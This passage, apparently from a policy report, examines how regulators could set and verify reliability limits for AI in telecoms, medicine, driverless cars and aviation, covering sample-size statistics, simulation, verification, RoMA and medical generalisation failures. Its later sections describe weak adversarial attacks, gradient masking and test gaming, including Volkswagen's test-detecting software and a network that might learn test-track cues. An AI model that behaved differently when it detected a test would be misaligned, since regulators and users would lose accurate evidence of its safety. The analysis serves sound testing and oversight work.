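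Outage reporting rules also depend on the number of people affected. In the United States, telephone companies generally have to report an outage to the FCC if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 people for half an hour. These reports give the regulator evidence it could later use to set a tolerance, though exceeding the limit is not an offence in itself. The 30-minute minimum fits AI poorly. If an automated system cuts off 10 million people and corrects itself after 20 minutes, the outage comes to 200 million user-minutes but is too short to meet the general test. Automated control could well make such failures more common, because software can both spread and reverse a mistake faster than people can.

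The closest precedent for a robustness threshold comes from the electricity grid. When lightning or a fallen tree short-circuits a power line, the voltage nearby collapses until protective equipment disconnects the line. Generators that switch off during the dip turn a brief fault into a power shortage. In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation although the panels were undamaged. Many of the inverters, the electronics that connect the panels to the grid, had incorrectly measured the distorted voltage as a dangerous fall in frequency.

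Grid rules therefore require generators to "ride through" such disturbances. Under a 2016 EU regulation, large plants connected at high voltage must stay connected even if the voltage briefly falls to zero. Each country's grid operator sets how long they must do so, between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. This is the layered arrangement that Tamponi and colleagues want for AI, except that here the lower layer sets a binding number. That number has a physical basis, because protective equipment usually needs about a tenth of a second to disconnect a faulty line, and a generator that stays connected slightly longer than that will survive most faults.

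A telecoms regulator could reason in the same way. Suppose that a traffic-steering system loses the measurements from a tenth of its cells, and the operator needs 30 seconds to put those cells on fixed settings. The AI then has to work without those measurements for at least 30 seconds. If the service as a whole is allowed to drop 2% of calls, the regulator could require the AI to keep 98% of calls connected during that time. The regulator would set the 98% requirement, and the operator would supply the 30-second figure and have to prove it in a drill.

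The comparison has limits. A voltage dip is described by its depth and duration, so a simple curve can show what a generator must withstand. A mobile network can lose measurements from any combination of thousands of cells, at any hour and with any number of people trying to call, and an AI that copes with one combination may fail on another.

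## Whether anyone can show that a system meets the limit

Testers can't try every combination of cells that might fail in a phone network, or every street a car might drive on, so they test a sample of conditions and calculate how high the failure rate could be given the results. A few hundred cases are enough for a limit such as 85% sensitivity. Limits on deaths and air crashes require far larger samples, so testing alone can rarely show that a system meets them before it goes into service, and sometimes can't show it at all.

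### What a clean record supports

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is why the driverless taxi could still have a miss rate as high as 0.5% after 600 clean runs in heavy rain. A tester needs 59 clean trials to claim 95% reliability and about 3,000 to claim 99.9%. The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system meets a limit of $10^{-7}$ failures per hour takes 30 million hours without a failure. For a limit of $10^{-9}$, it takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. Running many copies at once shortens the test but doesn't reduce the total operating hours needed.

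One failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the tester needs 47 million hours instead of 30 million to support a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The tester also has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If the tester plans for 30 million hours without a failure but would extend the test to 47 million after one, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%.

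Systems that meet the limit often fail such tests too. A system twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A developer can improve those odds by agreeing on a longer test that allows a few failures.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Video of one runway approach at ten frames a second, for example, provides very few independent trials. A car's clean safety record in Phoenix does not show how safely it would drive in Boston in January.

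It also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault might be. They argue that to be as confident as before the repair, the developer has to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Neural networks make this harder because retraining can change every weight, so the developer can't identify a part that the update left unchanged. If 1,000 driverless cars each drive ten hours a day and get new software every 30 days, each version runs for 300,000 hours. That supports a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour at best, which is 100 times the EU's suggested limit on deaths.

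A developer can keep some of the evidence from the old version of a system by running the old and new versions on the same recorded situations. If they behave differently in one situation in 10,000, the new version at worst fails in all of those, which adds at most $10^{-4}$ to the old bound on the failure probability per situation. That may be good enough for a system that reads scans, but it is far too much for a flight control system.

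### The results of 1993

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before anyone proposed putting neural networks in aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the possible ways around it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and that testing 10,000 copies together until the first failure would take 114 years.

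Developers could perhaps project a system's future failure rate from how the rate falls as they fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 bugs removed to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because rarer bugs take longer to appear.

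Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of large systems that found about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Redundancy is another possible way around the problem. If three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If each version made one error per million runs and the errors were independent, this would happen about three times per trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs, joint errors were much more common than independence predicts. Littlewood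 and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

Testing also can't show that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would claim a failure rate several hundred times too low.

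The runway example has the same weakness. Its network is allowed to miss one obstacle in 1,000, a rate that about 3,000 trials without a miss can support. Its radar is allowed to miss one in 100 of the obstacles that the network misses. If the two devices fail independently, 300 trials of the radar are enough to test this. If the tester can't assume independence, they have to measure the joint rate of one in 100,000 directly, which means testing both devices together on 300,000 obstacles.

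Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. An AI that decides once a night which transmitters to switch off comes close to this, since an operator can replay thousands of recorded nights in an afternoon. But those records may include only two floods, too few to show how reliably the AI handles them.

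Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. On their assumptions, a person who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t$ hours without failing should give it a one in two chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, that person must first see a billion hours without failure. Someone who starts with a strong belief in the program can test for less time, but their conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In their example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical life of a million hours must essentially have believed that claim before testing.

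A good development process could justify such a belief, and aviation relies on this when it gives software an assurance level instead of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it justifies much. If a method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If ten out of ten products have met their targets, this calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will miss. The calculation is pessimistic because it ignores what else engineers know about their methods. But it also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, which is optimistic for the first neural network in a cockpit.

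Standards bodies have not resolved the conflict. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that Britain's nuclear regulator limits the reliability that can be claimed for software. Under its guidelines, nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. Supporting a claim at that level takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible, and separate safety equipment has to provide the rest of the required reliability.

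### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

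Showing that the cars are better takes much longer:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better, with an 80% chance that the test detects it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% better, the 11 billion miles would become 215 billion. The mileage also depends on the required confidence. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough. They also treat the human fatality rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994, so a company could spend years proving that its cars beat an outdated rate.

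In 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. Over those miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (three, against an expected 58). Three is a small number, but even the 95% upper bound, 7.8 crashes, is about 86% below the expected number.

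An independent study by IIHS, the insurers' research institute, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These data support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the city streets where they operate. The evidence is thinner for individual cities. Waymo reports no serious crashes in three of its five areas, and the $3/n$ rule gives the highest rate still consistent with each of those records:

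| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, and only just safer in Austin. In Atlanta, a perfect record does not yet rule out that they are worse. Applying one city's result to another assumes that the two cities are alike, which is what robustness tests are meant to check.

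Several other claims about Waymo go beyond the evidence. Its figures for human drivers leave out motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the data come from urban roads the company had mapped in advance. The comparison is with average drivers, not the competent and careful driver of the UN rules. Waymo's cars drove these miles over years of software changes, so the data describe past versions better than the current one.

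The data are also not yet enough to settle the question about deaths. Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but its published results combine deaths with serious injuries. If one of the three serious crashes killed someone, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers rural roads and motorways, so it is the wrong benchmark for a city taxi.

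If Waymo's cars are as safe as they look, more miles will soon help to show it. Quartz reported a total of just over 220 million miles in March, which means that Waymo added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, it would reach 578 million miles around the start of 2028. If the cars' true death rate is 80% below the human rate, a test that allowed at most two deaths over that distance would have an 87% chance of showing that their rate is lower. If their true rate is only 20% lower, showing this would take more than 50 years at the same pace.

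Kalra and Paddock were right that companies couldn't gather this evidence from test drives before selling rides. Waymo gathered it largely by carrying passengers. A regulator that had demanded the evidence before allowing paid rides would never have received it, which is why Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as results come in.

### Simulation

Simulation seems to remove the problem, because 10,000 computers that each run 1,000 times faster than reality get through 3 billion hours in under two weeks. Testers can also skip the uneventful hours. With importance sampling, they generate rare, dangerous conditions much more often than these occur, then reduce the weight of each failure to compensate. If $p(x)$ is how often a condition $x$ occurs in reality and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the simulator, the estimate from $n$ runs is

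$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{failure on } x_i\right]\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a braking system can fail only when a pedestrian steps out into low sun, which happens on one trip in 10,000. Simulating 300 such encounters without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1% for those trips and one in a million for all trips. Supporting the same claim with ordinary trips would take 3 million simulated runs without a failure.

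The saving depends on three assumptions. The engineers have to know which conditions cause failures, because failures in heavy rain wouldn't appear in a simulation of low sun. They also have to know how common the condition is. If it occurs on one trip in 1,000, the true bound is ten times higher. Finally, the simulated glare has to affect the camera the same way real glare does.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest handling such assumptions conservatively, by supposing that the system fails whenever one of them is false. If one hour in 10,000 contains something that the simulator leaves out, the simulation cannot support a failure rate below $10^{-4}$ per hour, however long it runs. To support $10^{-9}$ this way, people would need to know that the simulator omits almost nothing that matters, which they can learn only by observing the real world for a very long time.

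Simulation gives stronger evidence when what must be simulated is simple. In collision avoidance, two aircraft follow the laws of motion, and a few numbers describe their encounter. A city street with pedestrians, reflections and roadworks is much harder to simulate.

### Proofs and certificates

Formal verification covers every input in a given range, not just a sample. A program takes the network's weights and a property such as "if the other aircraft is within this range of positions and speeds, the network never advises a left turn", and either proves the property or finds a counterexample. This is possible because many networks consist of simple units that either pass a number on or output zero. Once the program fixes which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations. But 300 units could have up to $2^{300}$ on-off combinations, too many to check one by one, so the program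 has to rule out whole groups of them at once.

Katz and colleagues verified the small networks in ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system. But Levy and Perl describe such methods as impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and a modern camera network has far more. Verification is NP-complete, which means no fast general method for it is known. The verifier also needs the network's weights, which a company may refuse to disclose.

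Even for a small network, the proof covers only a description of the world. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about all software proofs. If the altitude reading is wrong, a network with a perfect proof will give the proven advice for the wrong altitude. This limitation matters most for cameras, because nobody can write "a pedestrian in a raincoat" as a range of pixel values the way an engineer can write "an aircraft 2 km away" as a range of numbers.

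Randomized smoothing, the method that produces a certified radius, works for much larger networks. But the certificate still depends on sampling, because the tester has to estimate how often the winning answer comes up. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the $3/n$ rule supports a winning share of at least 99.7%, and with noise of strength 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.4. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation and raises the radius only to about 2.0.

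Each certificate also covers only one image. To claim that the network resists small changes on 99.9% of the images it will receive, the tester needs about 3,000 images that represent actual use, and the network must get every one right with a large enough certified radius. Smoothing therefore removes the need to search through possible changes to each image, but the tester still has to check many images. Smoothing also doesn't cover the effects of rain or a new scanner, which alter an image by much more than any certified radius.

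### RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Perl's proposal to separate the limit from its measurement depends on RoMA, a method that estimates how often random changes to an input cause a wrong answer. It needs only the network's outputs, so an outside laboratory can use it without seeing the weights. It works as follows:

1. The tester picks an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many randomly altered copies, none changed by more than a set amount.
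2. The network processes each copy. For each one, the tester records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. The tester uses a statistical check, the Anderson-Darling test, to see whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, a Box-Cox transformation rescales them to bring them closer to one.
4. The tester fits a bell curve to the scores and calculates how much of it lies beyond the confidence at which a wrong answer would count as a failure.

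RoMA avoids the $3/n$ rule in its last step. Suppose the wrong-answer scores of 1,000 copies average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure means a score above 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and about a billionth of a bell curve's area lies beyond it. The tester therefore estimates a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ from 1,000 samples with no failures, while counting failures would support only an upper limit of 0.3%.

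The whole gain comes from assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond any score the tester has seen. Suppose that one change in 100,000 triggers a different kind of mistake and sends the score to 0.9. A sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing such a change, so it will almost always pass the check for normality, even though the true failure rate would be 10,000 times the estimate.

Published comparisons of RoMA with exact methods can't validate a claim of one failure in a billion ($10^{-9}$). On ACAS Xu networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On slightly larger networks, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. In a test of language models on text with typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of answers would survive the errors, and the exact figure was 94.61%. That is accurate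 enough for a limit of 90%, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than $10^{-9}$.

With typing errors, the scores also often failed the check for normality, the method's main assumption, even after rescaling. The formal guarantee therefore did not apply, although the estimates were good. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the perturbation, for example by replacing words with others of similar meaning instead of mistyping letters. The guarantee would then cover word substitutions, but not the typing errors that users will continue to make. Their other suggestion, checking every possible change, works only when there are few changes to check.

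gRoMA extends the method from one input to a whole category. The tester draws a random sample of pedestrian photographs, applies RoMA to those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. A formula called Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the average is likely to be from the true value. To be 99% confident of a margin $t$ on one side, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

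photographs. For a margin of one percentage point, this is about 23,000. Levy and Perl present the formula as a way to calculate the sample size for a limit of $10^{-9}$ in advance, but do not give the answer, which is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. A laboratory that processed a million photographs a second would need some 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality is especially wasteful for rare failures, since simply counting failures would take 4.6 billion clean trials at the same confidence.

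RoMA excludes deliberate attacks. A larger sample would not change this, because an attacker may easily find harmful changes that are too rare to turn up in random sampling. Like *PRBench*, gRoMA leaves out photographs that the network got wrong before they were altered.

RoMA and gRoMA can therefore support limits of a few per cent, or perhaps a few tenths of a per cent, for random changes that a tester can generate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that industry has not adopted the methods and that they lack the decades of use that aviation's standards have had.

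### A draft standard for statistical tests

ISO/IEC is developing an international standard for statistical methods of assessing robustness, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-3, 2025). The text of 8 December 2025 is a draft for comment. An earlier part of the series covers formal methods.

The draft requires developers to define their own thresholds, normally before they design the system, and to justify them in writing. Developers who postpone the choice must set a threshold during design, based on a first measurement of performance. They can therefore see how the system scores before deciding what score is enough, which encourages the same modest declarations that weaken the EU's approach.

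Some of its other requirements would fix gaps in existing tests. Developers must test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as low sun with a scratched lens. When they adapt a network to a particular chip, which can mean rounding its numbers more coarsely, they should check that it still meets its thresholds. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect representative data and use it to test the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. A regulator could adopt these requirements and add its own limit and level of confidence.

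### What each sector can verify, and when

Under the $3/n$ rule, the limits discussed so far differ in when anyone could confirm them. The table gives the evidence needed for 95% confidence, assuming no failures in any row but the first, where the system may miss some cases.

| Limit | Evidence needed | When it could exist |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic system catches at least 85% of diseased scans | A few hundred diseased scans | Before approval |
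| A car hits the dummy in at most 1% of runs | 300 runs in each scenario | Before approval |
| A runway camera misses at most one obstacle in 1,000 | 3,000 varied obstacles | Before approval, with staged obstacles |
| A network AI causes an outage in at most one change in 10,000 | 30,000 changes, or 18 months in a region that makes 20,000 a year | In a trial or in service |
| A driverless fleet causes at most $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour | 30 million hours, or about five and a half years for 1,500 taxis | In service |
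| An aircraft function fails catastrophically at most $10^{-9}$ times per hour | 3 billion hours, or 1,000 years for 1,000 airliners | Not by counting failures |

In medicine, a trial can show before approval whether a system meets the main limit, but repeating the trial for different scanners and patient groups takes a lot of work. Testing six scanner models takes six sets of scans showing the disease, and dividing patients by age or ethnic group multiplies that number again. For a rare cancer, hospitals may see too few cases in a year for any trial, so only records from many hospitals after approval could confirm that the system meets the limit.

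Regulators can verify a car's braking and detection on a track before it enters service, and a company with safety drivers could collect the few million miles needed for evidence on injuries. Evidence on deaths can come only from cars in service. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours. Even if nobody had died, that would be roughly a third of the hours needed to show that the cars meet the EU's suggested figure.

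No one will ever confirm aviation's $10^{-9}$ limit by observing flights. A manufacturer can verify the network's own share of that limit once engineers have reduced it to something like one miss in 1,000, but regulators then have to accept an argument that the other components fail independently. Confirming the weaker limit of $10^{-5}$ for major failures takes only 300,000 flight hours, which a fleet of 1,000 airliners accumulates in about five weeks.

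Everyday limits are easiest to check in telecoms, because a large network handles enough calls in an hour to test a 2% limit on dropped calls. Operators can also run a new AI alongside the old system and compare their decisions before giving the AI control, although this won't show how the network would have reacted to the AI's decisions. Floods and nationwide faults are too rare and varied to assess statistically, so an operator can show only that the system kept working in particular drills.

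In every sector, limits on deliberate attacks are the hardest to verify. A regulator can learn little from a clean record about an attacker who has not tried yet. For small, precisely defined changes, a proof or a certified radius can show before approval that the system meets the limit. But for a sticker on a road sign or a forged stream of network measurements, testers can report only that the attacks they tried did not work.

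## Whether a system that passes stays safe in use

A system can meet its limit with high statistical confidence and still fail in use. The test may leave out conditions that matter, the manufacturer may tune the system to the test, or the system or its surroundings may change after approval. These problems need different remedies. Testing a medical imaging system on more scanners doesn't stop the manufacturer from tuning it to the test, and even a secret test provides little evidence of how the system will perform with a scanner the hospital buys next year.

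### Medical AI at new hospitals

The best-known evidence that medical test results don't carry over to other hospitals comes from AI that detects collapsed lungs. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training one type of network three times, each time on chest X-rays from a different American hospital, and testing all three versions at all three hospitals. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) reports that the version trained at Stanford was almost 10% less accurate elsewhere. In Boston, the gap in AUROC between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the version trained there, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two.

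These were the researchers' own networks, although *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) describes them as FDA-approved devices. Wu and colleagues also found that, for 93 of the 130 AI devices the FDA approved from 2015 to 2020, the public summary did not show whether anyone had tested the device at more than one site. The experiment therefore shows that a large loss is possible, but not how often it occurs in products on sale.

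A commercial product for the same task mostly did better. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports that software from Annalise-AI exceeded the FDA's benchmarks for triage devices overall, but its specificity fell below 80% in some groups of X-rays. The researchers think the software relied on other findings that often accompany a collapsed lung, so it raised an alarm even when the lung had recovered.

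Whether a model passes a test can depend on how the test defines success. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment when clinicians intervened. Epic's test therefore counted cases that clinicians had already noticed as successful predictions. Epic's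 figure was correct under that definition, and the model would have passed a minimum AUROC of 0.75.

Epic's second version predicts sepsis better than its first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. But each health system had first retuned the model on its own records, and the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss far more than 40% of cases.

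On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model gives those patients no useful warning, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there rather than 60%.

In the clearest recent example, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms, including 130 cancers, from three makes of machine used in Swiss breast screening. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers simulated recalling every woman who scored above a cut-off, first with one cut-off for all machines, then with a separate one for each.

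| Machine | Cancers | Caught with one cut-off | Caught with separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| All | 130 | 83.8% | 85.4% |

With the common cut-off, the program missed a third of the cancers on the Philips machine, despite a sensitivity score of 83.8%. The developer had trained the program mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. It gave Philips images much lower scores, so lowering the cut-off for them caught some of the missed cancers. The Philips sample had only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity on that machine could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The simulation is also harsher than real use, because the program is meant to assist radiologists, not decide alone.

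Losses of this kind are common but vary in size. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies, and every system in them did worse on outside data. One system's specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older accident patients, while another's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% at new hospitals.

*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding in the brain and found that sensitivity was 7 to 8% lower in clinical use than on benchmarks. On that evidence, a regulator who wants 85% sensitivity in use would have to require about 92% on the benchmark. The software was still useful at the lower level, as the time from a patient's arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 minutes to 68.

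### What recalls reveal

Recalls are the most accessible record of devices that passed and then failed. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation.

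A later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), supports the link less firmly. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, a typical device's estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The ranges around both figures are so wide that there may be no difference.

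Recalls are also a poor measure of lost accuracy. In the same data, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were only software. People notice a cracked sensor, but nobody recalls a program for missing more cancers on one make of mammography machine until a researcher compares the machines.

### Weak attacks and reworded questions

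Tests of a network's resistance to attack often use weak attacks. The resulting score is an upper bound on the network's true resistance, because an attack program can miss harmful changes, and a weak program misses more. If harmful changes exist for 400 of 1,000 road signs, the true score is 60%, but a quick attack that finds them for 100 signs gives a score of 90%, and a thorough one that finds them for 380 gives 62%.

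Some defences raise a network's robustness score without making it safer. Most attack programs follow the slope of the network's error to find inputs that it gets wrong. A defence that flattens the slope can block this search, but those inputs still exist and other methods can find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, includes a check that detected it in 11 of 12 known cases. AutoAttack combines several searches, including one that doesn't use the slope. When researchers ran it on published defences, almost all scored lower than their developers had reported.

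Even networks built to resist attack get modest scores. The standard comparison uses CIFAR-10 photographs and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. In *VanillaBench*, such networks classify 82% to 94% of clean photographs correctly, and 27% to 64% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 74% with its best network and estimated that larger ones would level off near 90%. People also score about 90% on these images, because roughly one altered photograph in ten no longer looks like what its label describes. To meet a 95% requirement, a network would therefore have to give some answers that people consider wrong.

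A future attack may lower even that 74%, so a rule has to specify the attack as well as the score, and a pass should expire when testers adopt a stronger attack.

Language models can lose accuracy without any attacker. In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation, without changing the meaning. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a single task differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts, although the typical spread was about 7.5 points. Today's models are far more capable, so the size of the effect may have changed. Still, a spread of 7.5 points is enough to decide whether a medical chatbot meets a minimum of 85%, and a developer who is allowed to choose the layout will choose a favourable one. The tester could instead draw several wordings at random and apply the minimum to the worst result, or at least to the average.

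### Designing to the test

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began crashing cars at 64 km/h into a barrier that strikes only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top rating, "good". *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports what happened when seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings were crashed on the passenger's side. Only one performed as well on that side. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 33 cm further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side.

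Manufacturers weren't cheating by improving the driver's side first. IIHS had encouraged them to do so if it would bring improvements sooner, because every car on the road has a driver. But some cars with weaker passenger sides looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers removed, so only another crash could reveal the difference.

An older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's front, had not produced the same gap. IIHS repeated it on the passenger's side of two models, and both did well. Its engineers noted that countries where people drive on the left run the older test on the opposite side, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. When IIHS extended the newer test to the passenger's side, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned good ratings, according to The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications*.

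Tests of automatic braking may have a similar gap. The pedestrian dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. For IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers dressed an adult dummy in other outfits and drove three cars towards it at 40 km/h in the dark, with and without street lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips like a road worker's, the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did not slow down. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

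IIHS doesn't know why the strips interfered with the two systems, so the results don't prove that Honda or Mazda had designed for the standard outfit. The Honda, which had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time braking, also failed to slow for a dummy in black on an unlit road with its low beams on. For a dummy in white, it cut its speed by an average of 95% under weak street lighting, 62% under lighting twice as bright, and not at all in the dark. Some of that variation may be chance, but testers can't assume that a system that passes in dim light will also pass in better light.

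In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and to switch on the full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. A neural network could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a braking system on video from test tracks, the network may learn to rely on the moving platform under the pedestrian dummy, which real pedestrians don't have.

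Designing a product narrowly for a test is profitable when the manufacturer knows exactly what the test will be and can improve the result for less money than improving the product in general. Carmakers knew which corner of the car IIHS would hit, and strengthening one corner costs less than strengthening two. Narrow design is even more profitable when the product can detect when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could. The FDA's test for glucose monitors is harder to exploit, because the manufacturer can't choose how patients' glucose will vary during the study.

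### Varied, secret and randomised tests

A regulator can publish a wide range of conditions and keep the selection for each test secret. Suppose a list contains 200 combinations of clothing, lighting and walking speed, and a car hits the dummy in 20 of them. Ten combinations drawn at random have about a 66% chance of including at least one of the 20, and 30 have about a 97% chance. A manufacturer that neglects a tenth of the list therefore risks failing. NHTSA's braking standard already takes this approach to speed, letting the agency test at any speed within a range.

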